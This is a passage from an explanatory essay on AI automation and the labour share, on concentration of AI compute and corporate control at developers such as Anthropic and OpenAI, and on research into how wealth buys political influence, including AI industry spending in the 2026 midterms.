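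Some economists doubt his model's assumption that compute can do all the necessary work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes physical tasks more expensive to automate than mental ones, and finds that the labour share can stay above zero even with unlimited compute if people keep doing some of the physical work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will still be needed to check what machines produce and to take responsibility for mistakes. Both are objections to full automation itself, and they would no longer hold if robots became cheap enough or if AI could be trusted to check AI.

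### Will people still pay for people?

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects labour to keep a substantial share of income even if machines could produce everything people do now, because some customers want a human being to be involved. He is thinking of teachers, nurses and therapists as much as performers. He also notes that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas. As automated goods become cheap, spending should move to such services, much as it moved away from food when farms mechanised. The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent today. Imas cites an estimate that more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors happen because rising incomes change what people want to buy.

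He also has evidence from an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Exclusivity raised a print's value by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. Buyers seem to regard AI work as something anyone could have more of. But people buy art partly because of who made it, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether they would pay extra for a human accountant.

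A mild preference for human work could be enough, as a calculation in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) makes clear. Trammell, who wrote it, describes a consumer's satisfaction, u, as

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K now means the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Prices, however, follow the value of the last unit bought, and that falls very quickly for machine-made goods once people have plenty of them. If L stays at 1, people spend 9 percent of their budget on human services when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The labour share approaches 100 percent although people could live very well without any human services.

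Trammell still expects the labour share to approach zero, because he doubts that people will stop wanting more of what machines make. In the conversation with Patel, he said that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people with enough horses and yurts would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented new things to buy instead. Rivals in a war or a lawsuit may also keep spending on machines to stay ahead of each other. And human services take up customers' time, which matters more when they could spend it on very good alternatives. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and the wages paid there less than 0.6 percent. These figures are weaker evidence against Imas, whose category includes health care and education.

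Imas and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Imas says that the labour share may well shrink and denies only that it will go to zero, while Trammell concedes that it could go either way. It would help to know how much customers would pay to keep a person involved, but Imas complains that hardly anyone has collected such data. The answer also depends on who is rich. If the people who save most prefer more data centres to more waiters, their preferences will count for more as their wealth grows, and the labour share will fall even if everyone else values human service. Even if the labour share stayed high, a few star performers could receive most of it.

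### Does capital run out of good uses?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make capital a much better substitute for labour. He writes that the capital share might then climb to 70 percent, but that this is very different from 100. He thinks it could reach 100 percent if people became perfect substitutes for machines and their labour was worthless, or if capital grew without limit. But perfect substitutes needn't be worthless. In the bottom row of the table above, the wage doesn't change, because a worker who does the same job as a machine is worth what the machine costs to rent. So in both cases, capital has to keep growing for its share to reach 100 percent.

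Full automation will keep concentrating wealth only as long as the return on capital covers depreciation and compensates savers for waiting. Albrecht supposes that AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and that savers want another 3 percent. For wealth to keep concentrating, capital would then have to earn more than 33 percent a year before depreciation, no matter how much had already accumulated.

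The production function shows how accumulation can stop even with a high elasticity. Let σ be 2 and the capital share one third, as before, and suppose capital earns 12 percent before depreciation. As people accumulate more capital, the return falls toward 4 percent but never below it. If savers need 8 percent to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, they stop when capital per worker has quadrupled, and the capital share settles at 50 percent. Accumulation would never stop if better technology more than doubled the output from any given amount of capital and labour, because the return would then always exceed 8 percent. If savers needed Albrecht's 33 percent instead, output would have to rise more than eightfold.

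His figure probably exaggerates the obstacle. Most of the 30 percent is obsolescence, which happens because a new chip does more for the same price. The owner of the old chip loses money, but the next investor gets more computing for each dollar. The capital stock's capabilities can therefore grow very fast even while existing chips lose value.

Albrecht also measures inequality by the capital share alone, which ignores who owns the capital. He admits this is a big assumption. A capital share of 70 percent limits income inequality, but only at a high level. If one family owned all the capital and everyone else earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.7, above the South African record. If Albrecht is right, inequality doesn't grow without limit, but the labour share could still fall by half.

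Land is another possible limit, since robots need sites, minerals and energy. Trammell and Patel think this limit is distant, because the share of income from natural resources is low and shows few signs of rising. They expect that share to approach 100 percent only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Scarce land wouldn't keep the labour share from falling, because the income would go to landowners, who are owners of capital in the broad sense. Inequality would then depend on who owned the land.

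Restrepo's reassurance about wages might not hold if data-centre operators outbid workers in a zone without AI for the land and electricity they would still need. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, but answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land, so a tenant could become poorer even as the total rose.

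### What the labour share has done so far

Trammell and Patel report that the capital share in rich countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent. It recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming, though the figure for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Economists disagree about whether the labour share has fallen at all, so the 44 percent figure may not be the beginning of the change Trammell and Patel predict. Imas says accounting rules have changed a good deal in the past thirty or forty years, and cites a paper that finds no decline under consistent rules. The rules can matter because some income is hard to classify. A self-employed plumber, for example, earns money with his work and with his van, and statisticians have to decide how much to attribute to each. Even a real fall could have causes other than automation, such as the weaker bargaining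 power Korinek and Stiglitz described.

A steady labour share would be poor evidence that automation is harmless, since the elasticity could stay below 1 until machines no longer needed people and then rise. Trammell suggests looking at single products and counting the labour in their whole supply chains. Measured this way, the capital share for American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50 percent, so people still do much of the work of producing them. A rise toward 100 percent for some product would be a much clearer sign of full automation than a change of a few points in the national total. It wouldn't show where the national share was heading, because people might soon have enough of that product and spend their money on something that still required labour.

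Computing followed that pattern until recently. Patel recalls a finding by the economist Charles Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. But Patel says that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. Demand for compute may have started to keep up with supply, as the case for a rising capital share requires. A temporary shortage of chips would also raise the rent, though.

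The national figures also don't show who owns the capital. The labour share would be the same whether every citizen held an equal stake in the data centres or one family owned them all.

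## Who controls AI compute, models and money today?

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, the research organisation that published it, based this estimate on company reports and analysts' figures. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any compute and rent it instead, often from companies that build competing models. So one company can own a chip, another can decide what it computes, and a third can use the result.

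### Chips

Nvidia designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also makes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC and ASML have leverage because almost every frontier developer would suffer if they stopped deliveries, but neither company decides what developers train or who may use the models.

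According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same maximum speed at a simple kind of arithmetic. This measure is rough because it ignores differences in memory and software.

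Nvidia's sales are less concentrated than ownership of compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13 percent, Amazon and Google for 9 percent each, and Oracle for 7 or 8 percent. Nvidia reported that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of this revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that sales to everyone else were growing faster.

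### Data centres

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 percent, the equivalent of around five million H100 chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, and their share has been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to come anywhere near closing the gap.

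Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some of the compute it counts as owned by a technology company may belong partly to outside investors or serve as security for a loan. Its figures are therefore better evidence of who controls the chips than of who would get the money if someone sold them.

Spending on new data centres is so large that it could change these shares quickly. Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $110 billion in 2025, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, though not all of it went on AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Investment on this scale already takes most of the leading investors' operating profits, so even they may not be able to keep increasing it at the same rate.

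OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Most of that money goes to renting other companies' machines.

### How concentrated is the use of compute?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The last two columns below are calculated from those estimates. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought his AI company, xAI.

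| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90 percent range | Share among the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% | 101 |
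| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The total in the last column is a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It ranges from close to 0, for a market with very many small firms, to 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. Under American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The total here, 2,219, is above that threshold mainly because the calculation includes only five firms. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so these five are fairly evenly matched.

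The index also depends on what counts as the market. Epoch AI's central estimate is that compute equivalent to about 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025. If shares are measured against that total, the five developers add only about 325 points to the index. The rest of the compute went to smaller developers, to other companies running openly published models, and to systems that do different work, such as choosing the posts in an Instagram feed. Google's AI laboratory probably used less than half of Google's compute.

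A competition index treats each firm as independent. If Google could direct Anthropic's compute as well as its own, the index for the five firms would rise from 2,219 to about 3,220. Google supplies Anthropic with compute and owns part of the company, so which figure is right depends on whether either of these gives Google that control.

### Who can give orders inside the developers?

Directors can normally replace the executives who run an AI developer, and whoever has a majority of the shareholder votes can normally replace the directors. Founders in AI and other industries often keep that majority after selling most of the company, by giving themselves shares with extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than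 one class of shares.

Musk has the firmest control. He had roughly 85 percent of the votes at SpaceX in May 2026, shortly before it went public, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. A director or chief executive with that many votes is hard to remove at any company, but SpaceX adds further protection. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only holders of the shares with ten votes each can remove him, and he holds nearly all of those. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that this is unusual, since the board can normally dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can't easily sue either, because Texas law lets SpaceX block lawsuits from groups that own less than 3 percent of the stock. Musk has more control at SpaceX than he once said he wanted at Tesla, his car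 company, where he wanted enough to steer it well, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but they gave up their executive posts in 2019. Others now run Google and direct its compute and models, but Page and Brin could replace them.

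Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus describes a more complicated arrangement. The table is based on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Lichtenberg's account.

| Share class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of general votes, shared among them | Yes |
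| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the F share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Each founder will also have about 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That gives the seven about 61 percent of the votes when they act together, although they own only about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their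 equity, which would hardly reduce their control.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote, whereas Musk needs no one else's support. The more often the founders disagree, the more this limits Amodei's power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes them as a close-knit group that left OpenAI together in 2020 and has stayed together since.

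The trust is a more independent check. Its trustees, who include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who would. But this takes time, and directors can only object to a decision they have heard about. If executives misused an unreleased model for a few weeks, the trustees might not find out until afterwards.

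A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI. In a reorganisation in October 2025, it took about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held about 27 percent. Later share sales may have reduced both stakes, but the foundation's right to choose the directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Its oversight was weakened because almost the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards at the time, and so were mostly overseeing themselves. The terms may change again if OpenAI goes public, which it was already preparing to do in late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

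In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the employees had the leverage to undo the decision because nobody could replace them. They used that leverage to protect an executive from his board, but they might also use it to resist him. A developer that had automated most of its research would no longer have to fear either kind of walkout.

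### Investors and suppliers

Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in June 2026, with a contractual limit of 15 percent. That is more than the seven founders own combined, but Google's shares carry almost no votes. Google has also promised Anthropic up to $40 billion more, $30 billion of it only if Anthropic meets milestones. Conditions like these can give an investor influence without votes, because a developer that needs the next payment has a reason to keep its investor satisfied, at least until it can raise the money elsewhere.

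Some companies that supply AI developers also invest in them. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Part of the investment thus returns to the investors as sales. Sovereign funds, including Qatar's and Singapore's, have also bought stakes in frontier developers. A minority stake gives a foreign government a share of the profits, and perhaps a hearing from the executives if they want more of its money, but it doesn't let the government decide what the developer trains.

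Musk may have more immediate leverage over Anthropic than any other supplier. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre. Colossus 1 alone equals about a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on the company's finances by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus sets the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and lets either side cancel on ninety days' notice. Musk can't tell Anthropic what to run on these machines, but he could use the cancellation clause to take them away from Anthropic, which competes with xAI.

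He would lose a lot of income by doing so, and Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Having several suppliers protects a developer from any one of them, but less so when chips are scarce, because the others may have no spare capacity.

Lenders also have a claim on some of the hardware. One company was set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic, and it has borrowed about $35 billion to do so. Broadcom, which supplies these chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders and Broadcom would have to settle who bore the loss, and another developer might end up with the chips.

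### Models and the people who use them

Many more people can use frontier models than own or direct them. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 with it over twelve months. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue, but none accounted for more than 10 percent.

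Many of these customers build applications, such as programs that draft contracts or answer patients' questions, on a model they neither own nor direct. An application company can depend less on one developer by making its product work with several models. A developer that gets a quarter of its revenue from five customers also depends on them.

Developers' own need for compute can leave less for their customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers. The same chips can often do either job, so a developer that wanted faster research could give customers slower service or tighter limits without formally withdrawing anything.

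Cloud companies make this harder because they sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control over the compute that runs those services and be unable to move it to research. The customer's access then depends partly on the cloud company, which has its own contract to honour.

### Is access getting narrower or wider?

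Competing at the frontier has become much more expensive. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. AI chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so a fixed budget would have bought only about 1.7 times as much at the end of those two years as at the start. Scarcity has added to the expense. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. New capacity is also slow to arrive. In July, the data-centre operator TeraWulf recorded a lease for 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver only in 2027 and 2028. For comparison, all of OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

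OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger part of the world's compute. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration, in which the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share is then

20% × (4/3)^t

after t years, which is about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. The calculation is better at showing that these growth rates can't last than at predicting 2030. As the two companies approached the whole supply, they could grow no faster than the industry, and the industry could keep up their pace only by more than doubling its investment every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

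Although staying at the frontier is getting more expensive, reaching last year's frontier is getting cheaper, because the price of a given amount of computing falls in most years and developers keep finding ways to achieve the same performance with less of it. A hospital that needs a model to summarise patients' notes may not need the best one, so its access is widening even if the best model costs ten times as much to train as the one before.

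Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't withdraw it. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek produce some of the strongest open-weight models, although Chinese companies own a small share of the world's compute. The amount of compute a developer has is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its models, at least among developers that already have a lot.

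Such a short lag makes it difficult for any closed developer to keep a capability to itself for long. But a company that catches up may decide to sell its next model instead of publishing the weights. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models are enough to disperse power, because the best closed models may keep or extend their lead and because people may need capital to make much use of the open ones. The second reason is strongest for work that improves with scale, such as testing molecules for a new drug.

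The lead could also grow if developers stopped selling their best models. Vincent and colleagues observe that AI laboratories try to train their models on the output of the leading ones. A developer that keeps its best system inside the company denies competitors that output as well as the use of the system. The four-month lag was measured while frontier developers were still selling most of what they built, and it may not hold if they stop.

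Access to some models narrowed in 2026. The model that Sumner used to translate Bun, for example, was not yet on sale, and developers opened some of their other new models to only a few customers at first. They can have good reasons for this, such as testing a model that might help people break into computer systems. Competition between developers still remained strong, because the five largest had broadly comparable amounts of compute and open-weight models were close behind. Competition gives developers a reason to sell, since a withheld model earns no money. That reason weakens if a developer gains more from using a model for its own research than from selling it, and competitors may then all hold back their best models at the same time.

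## How much political influence does wealth buy in democracies?

The founders and investors behind the leading AI companies can spend part of their wealth on politics, and several did in 2026. A rich person can try to win votes by paying for advertisements and campaign workers, or can seek meetings with the officials who make decisions. He may also try to change policy, for example through lobbying, or change what the public hears by buying a newspaper or television station. One of these methods can work while another fails. A donor may get an hour with a senator who then votes against him, and a newspaper owner can influence thousands of readers without meeting any politician.

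### Why the obvious comparisons mislead

American candidates who raise more money than their opponents usually win. This would be true even if money had no effect, because donors who want the winner's gratitude give to the candidate they expect to win. But rich supporters may also rush money to a candidate who is in trouble, which makes the money look useless if she loses anyway. It is similarly hard to tell whether donations change legislators' votes. An oil company gives to politicians who already favour drilling, often because their constituents work in oil, so they might vote the same way without its money.

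The influence of wealth on policy is even harder to measure, because rich and middle-income people often want the same things. If a government cuts a tax that both groups dislike, nobody can tell from the result which group it was trying to please.

### Whose wishes become policy?

The best-known evidence that rich Americans strongly influence government policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens had collected survey questions about 1,779 national policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, he estimated the share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income who supported it, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. The government adopted about 45 percent of the proposals that four in five people at the 90th percentile favoured, and about 18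 percent of those that only one in five favoured. Once Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of these affluent people and of interest groups, support at the 50th percentile barely predicted adoption. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

The affluent people in these data are not very rich. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) puts the 90th percentile at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires exercised much of the influence they detected, but had no data on what such people wanted.

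Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted how often a majority of the affluent disagreed with a majority of the middle on the same proposals. They agreed on 89.6 percent. In the 185 disagreements, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that could easily be chance. The affluent had a clearer advantage in getting new policies passed. When only they favoured a proposal, the government adopted it 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when only the middle did. A count of wins may understate the advantage of the affluent, since one tax law can matter more than ten minor laws, but Branham and colleagues saw no sign that the affluent did especially well on economic policy.

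Middle-income people often get what they want because they agree with the affluent, but this doesn't show that they have power. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would be if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent, even on issues where support in the two groups differs. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, and his objection matters for automation because the coincidence may not last. A teacher and a bricklayer both live on wages. If the teacher's grandchildren lived on shares and the bricklayer's on payments from the state, they would probably disagree about taxing capital, and it would then matter a great deal which of them politicians had been following.

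Gilens looked only at proposals on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Support among the poor seemed to make no difference to whether these proposals were adopted. Enns argues that this method can give the same result even when politicians listen to everyone equally. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. These invented figures show how it works.

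| Proposals | Few poor people in favour | Many poor people in favour |
|---|---|---|
| More popular with the rich | 60 of 150 adopted (40%) | 25 of 50 adopted (50%) |
| More popular with the poor | 10 of 50 adopted (20%) | 45 of 150 adopted (30%) |
| All | 70 of 200 adopted (35%) | 70 of 200 adopted (35%) |

In each of the first two rows, wide support among the poor raises the adoption rate by ten points. The increase vanishes in the bottom row because most proposals with little support among the poor are ones the rich like more, and those pass more often anyway, as they do in the real data. The reason may be organised interests or the politicians' own opinions rather than obedience to the affluent.

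Enns then simulated a government on which both groups had the same influence, 0.164. Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives with the real data. After a correction for the paradox, the estimates from the real data are 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. But these near-equal estimates don't show that politicians listen to the poor. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the corrected estimates were again nearly equal, because opinions in the two groups rise and fall together. Gilens's data therefore can't show which group has influence.

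They are more useful for comparing the public as a whole with organised groups, whose positions are largely unrelated to public opinion. Enns finds that support from the public and support from business groups both predict adoption. The estimate for the public is larger, at 3.11 against 2.37, but the difference is within the margin of error. The estimate for unions and other mass-membership groups is 1.11.

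Other critics reach similar conclusions. Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent by neglecting that of political parties.

If American politicians favour affluent people because they need donations, the bias should be smaller in countries where parties need fewer donations. Germany is a good test because its parties get most of their income from state funding and membership fees. In 2013, donations made up 20 percent of the Christian Democrats' income and 9 percent of the Social Democrats'. *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich* (Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer, 2018) compared 842 proposals from German surveys between 1980 and 2013 with what the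 government then did. Decisions tended to match richer people's opinions, but had no relationship, or even a negative one, with poor people's opinions. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, 2021) found a bias toward the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden.

These studies follow Gilens's design, so Enns's doubts may apply to them as well. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024), a broader European comparison covering about 3,000 policy questions, found a smaller difference. Persson and Sundell also tested whether economic inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or turnout could explain why the rich do better in some countries than in others. None of them did, according to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*. Donations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason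 European governments favour people with good salaries. Another possible reason is that most members of parliament are well-paid graduates themselves. Nobody has used this method to test how much influence a billionaire can have over policy.

### Why so little money?

Companies spend far less on politics than we would expect if they could buy government decisions. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took it up in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In 2000, the American government bought about $134 billion of goods and services from defence contractors. Companies and individuals connected with the industry gave roughly $13 million to candidates and parties for that year's elections. If donations determined who got the contracts, a company could make large profits by giving slightly more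 than its competitors, and donations would soon rise.

Ansolabehere and colleagues found that most campaign money came from individuals rather than interest groups, and that people gave more as their incomes grew. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations changed legislators' votes. About three in four of the results showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. In their own analysis, the link between donations and votes nearly disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences among legislators and among constituencies.

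American law has changed since then. Court decisions in 2010 led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth on the Political Process* reports that the share of political donations from wealthy people has grown almost fivefold, and argues that their money makes politicians vote more in line with their interests. The second claim conflicts with the older evidence, and is convincing only if the new estimates separate the effect of donations from donors' preference for politicians who already agree with them.

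Tullock's puzzle, why so little money is spent on politics given how much government policy is worth, remains even at today's levels of spending. Public First, a political group that Anthropic helps to fund, spent about $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for a day and a half of computing.

Another, less reassuring explanation for low spending is that the threat of spending may be enough. A super PAC with $100 million in the bank may deter legislators from proposing a law it dislikes without spending any of the money. Studies of donations and votes would not detect this, because there would be no donation to record and no vote on the law.

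### What donors and lobbyists get

The effect of money on access is easier to measure, because researchers can run an experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that these members were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment rules out the possibility that donors get meetings only because they are better informed or connected, but it did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

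Companies pay well for such access. *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. They still had the same skills and knowledge of the law, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes the outcome. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang analysed all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying spending had only a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, but the average return was more than 130 percent. Suppose a law is worth $2.3 billion to a group of companies, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected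 gain is $2.3 million, a profit of 130 percent. Kang's figure depends on a model of how companies decide what to spend, so it is less certain than an experimental result. Such a high return also makes Tullock's puzzle harder to explain, since companies could apparently have earned more by lobbying more.

### Votes and the news

Campaign money has little effect on how people vote in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns visited, telephoned or wrote to some voters and left similar voters alone. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet shortly before the election doesn't change that. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate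 and can't rely on party labels. Television advertising may also have more effect than leaflets. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that advertisements mattered more in contests for lower offices than for the presidency, probably because voters know less about the candidates for lower offices.

A media owner can reach people every evening for years. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared 9,256 American towns, using the fact that cable companies added Fox News in some towns before others. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel, a small difference but larger than the margin that has decided some presidential elections.

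Fox News was a new channel, whereas *Local News and National Politics* (Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, 2019) examines existing stations that changed owners. It compares the news programmes of local television stations that the broadcasting company Sinclair bought in 2017 with those of other stations in the same areas. After the purchase, the Sinclair stations covered more national politics and less local politics, and their coverage moved to the right, but they lost only a few viewers. An owner can therefore change what people hear without driving most of them away, at least when they are used to a station and also watch it for the weather and the football.

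### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

Two groups with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants a light national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. Public First wants stricter rules and is more willing to let states make them. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the groups differ less than their slogans suggest, since both accept some regulation.

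After the election, NDTV Profit (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, had spent more than $63 million. Both sums were much smaller than the $166 million from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the more than $445 million from Elon Musk.

Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped to write New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for AI developers, lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Lasher had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups in favour of AI safety spent $19 million to help Bores. Outside spending on the two sides was therefore roughly equal, and Lasher was already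 the favourite, so the result is not clear proof of what the industry's money can do. Lasher then told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

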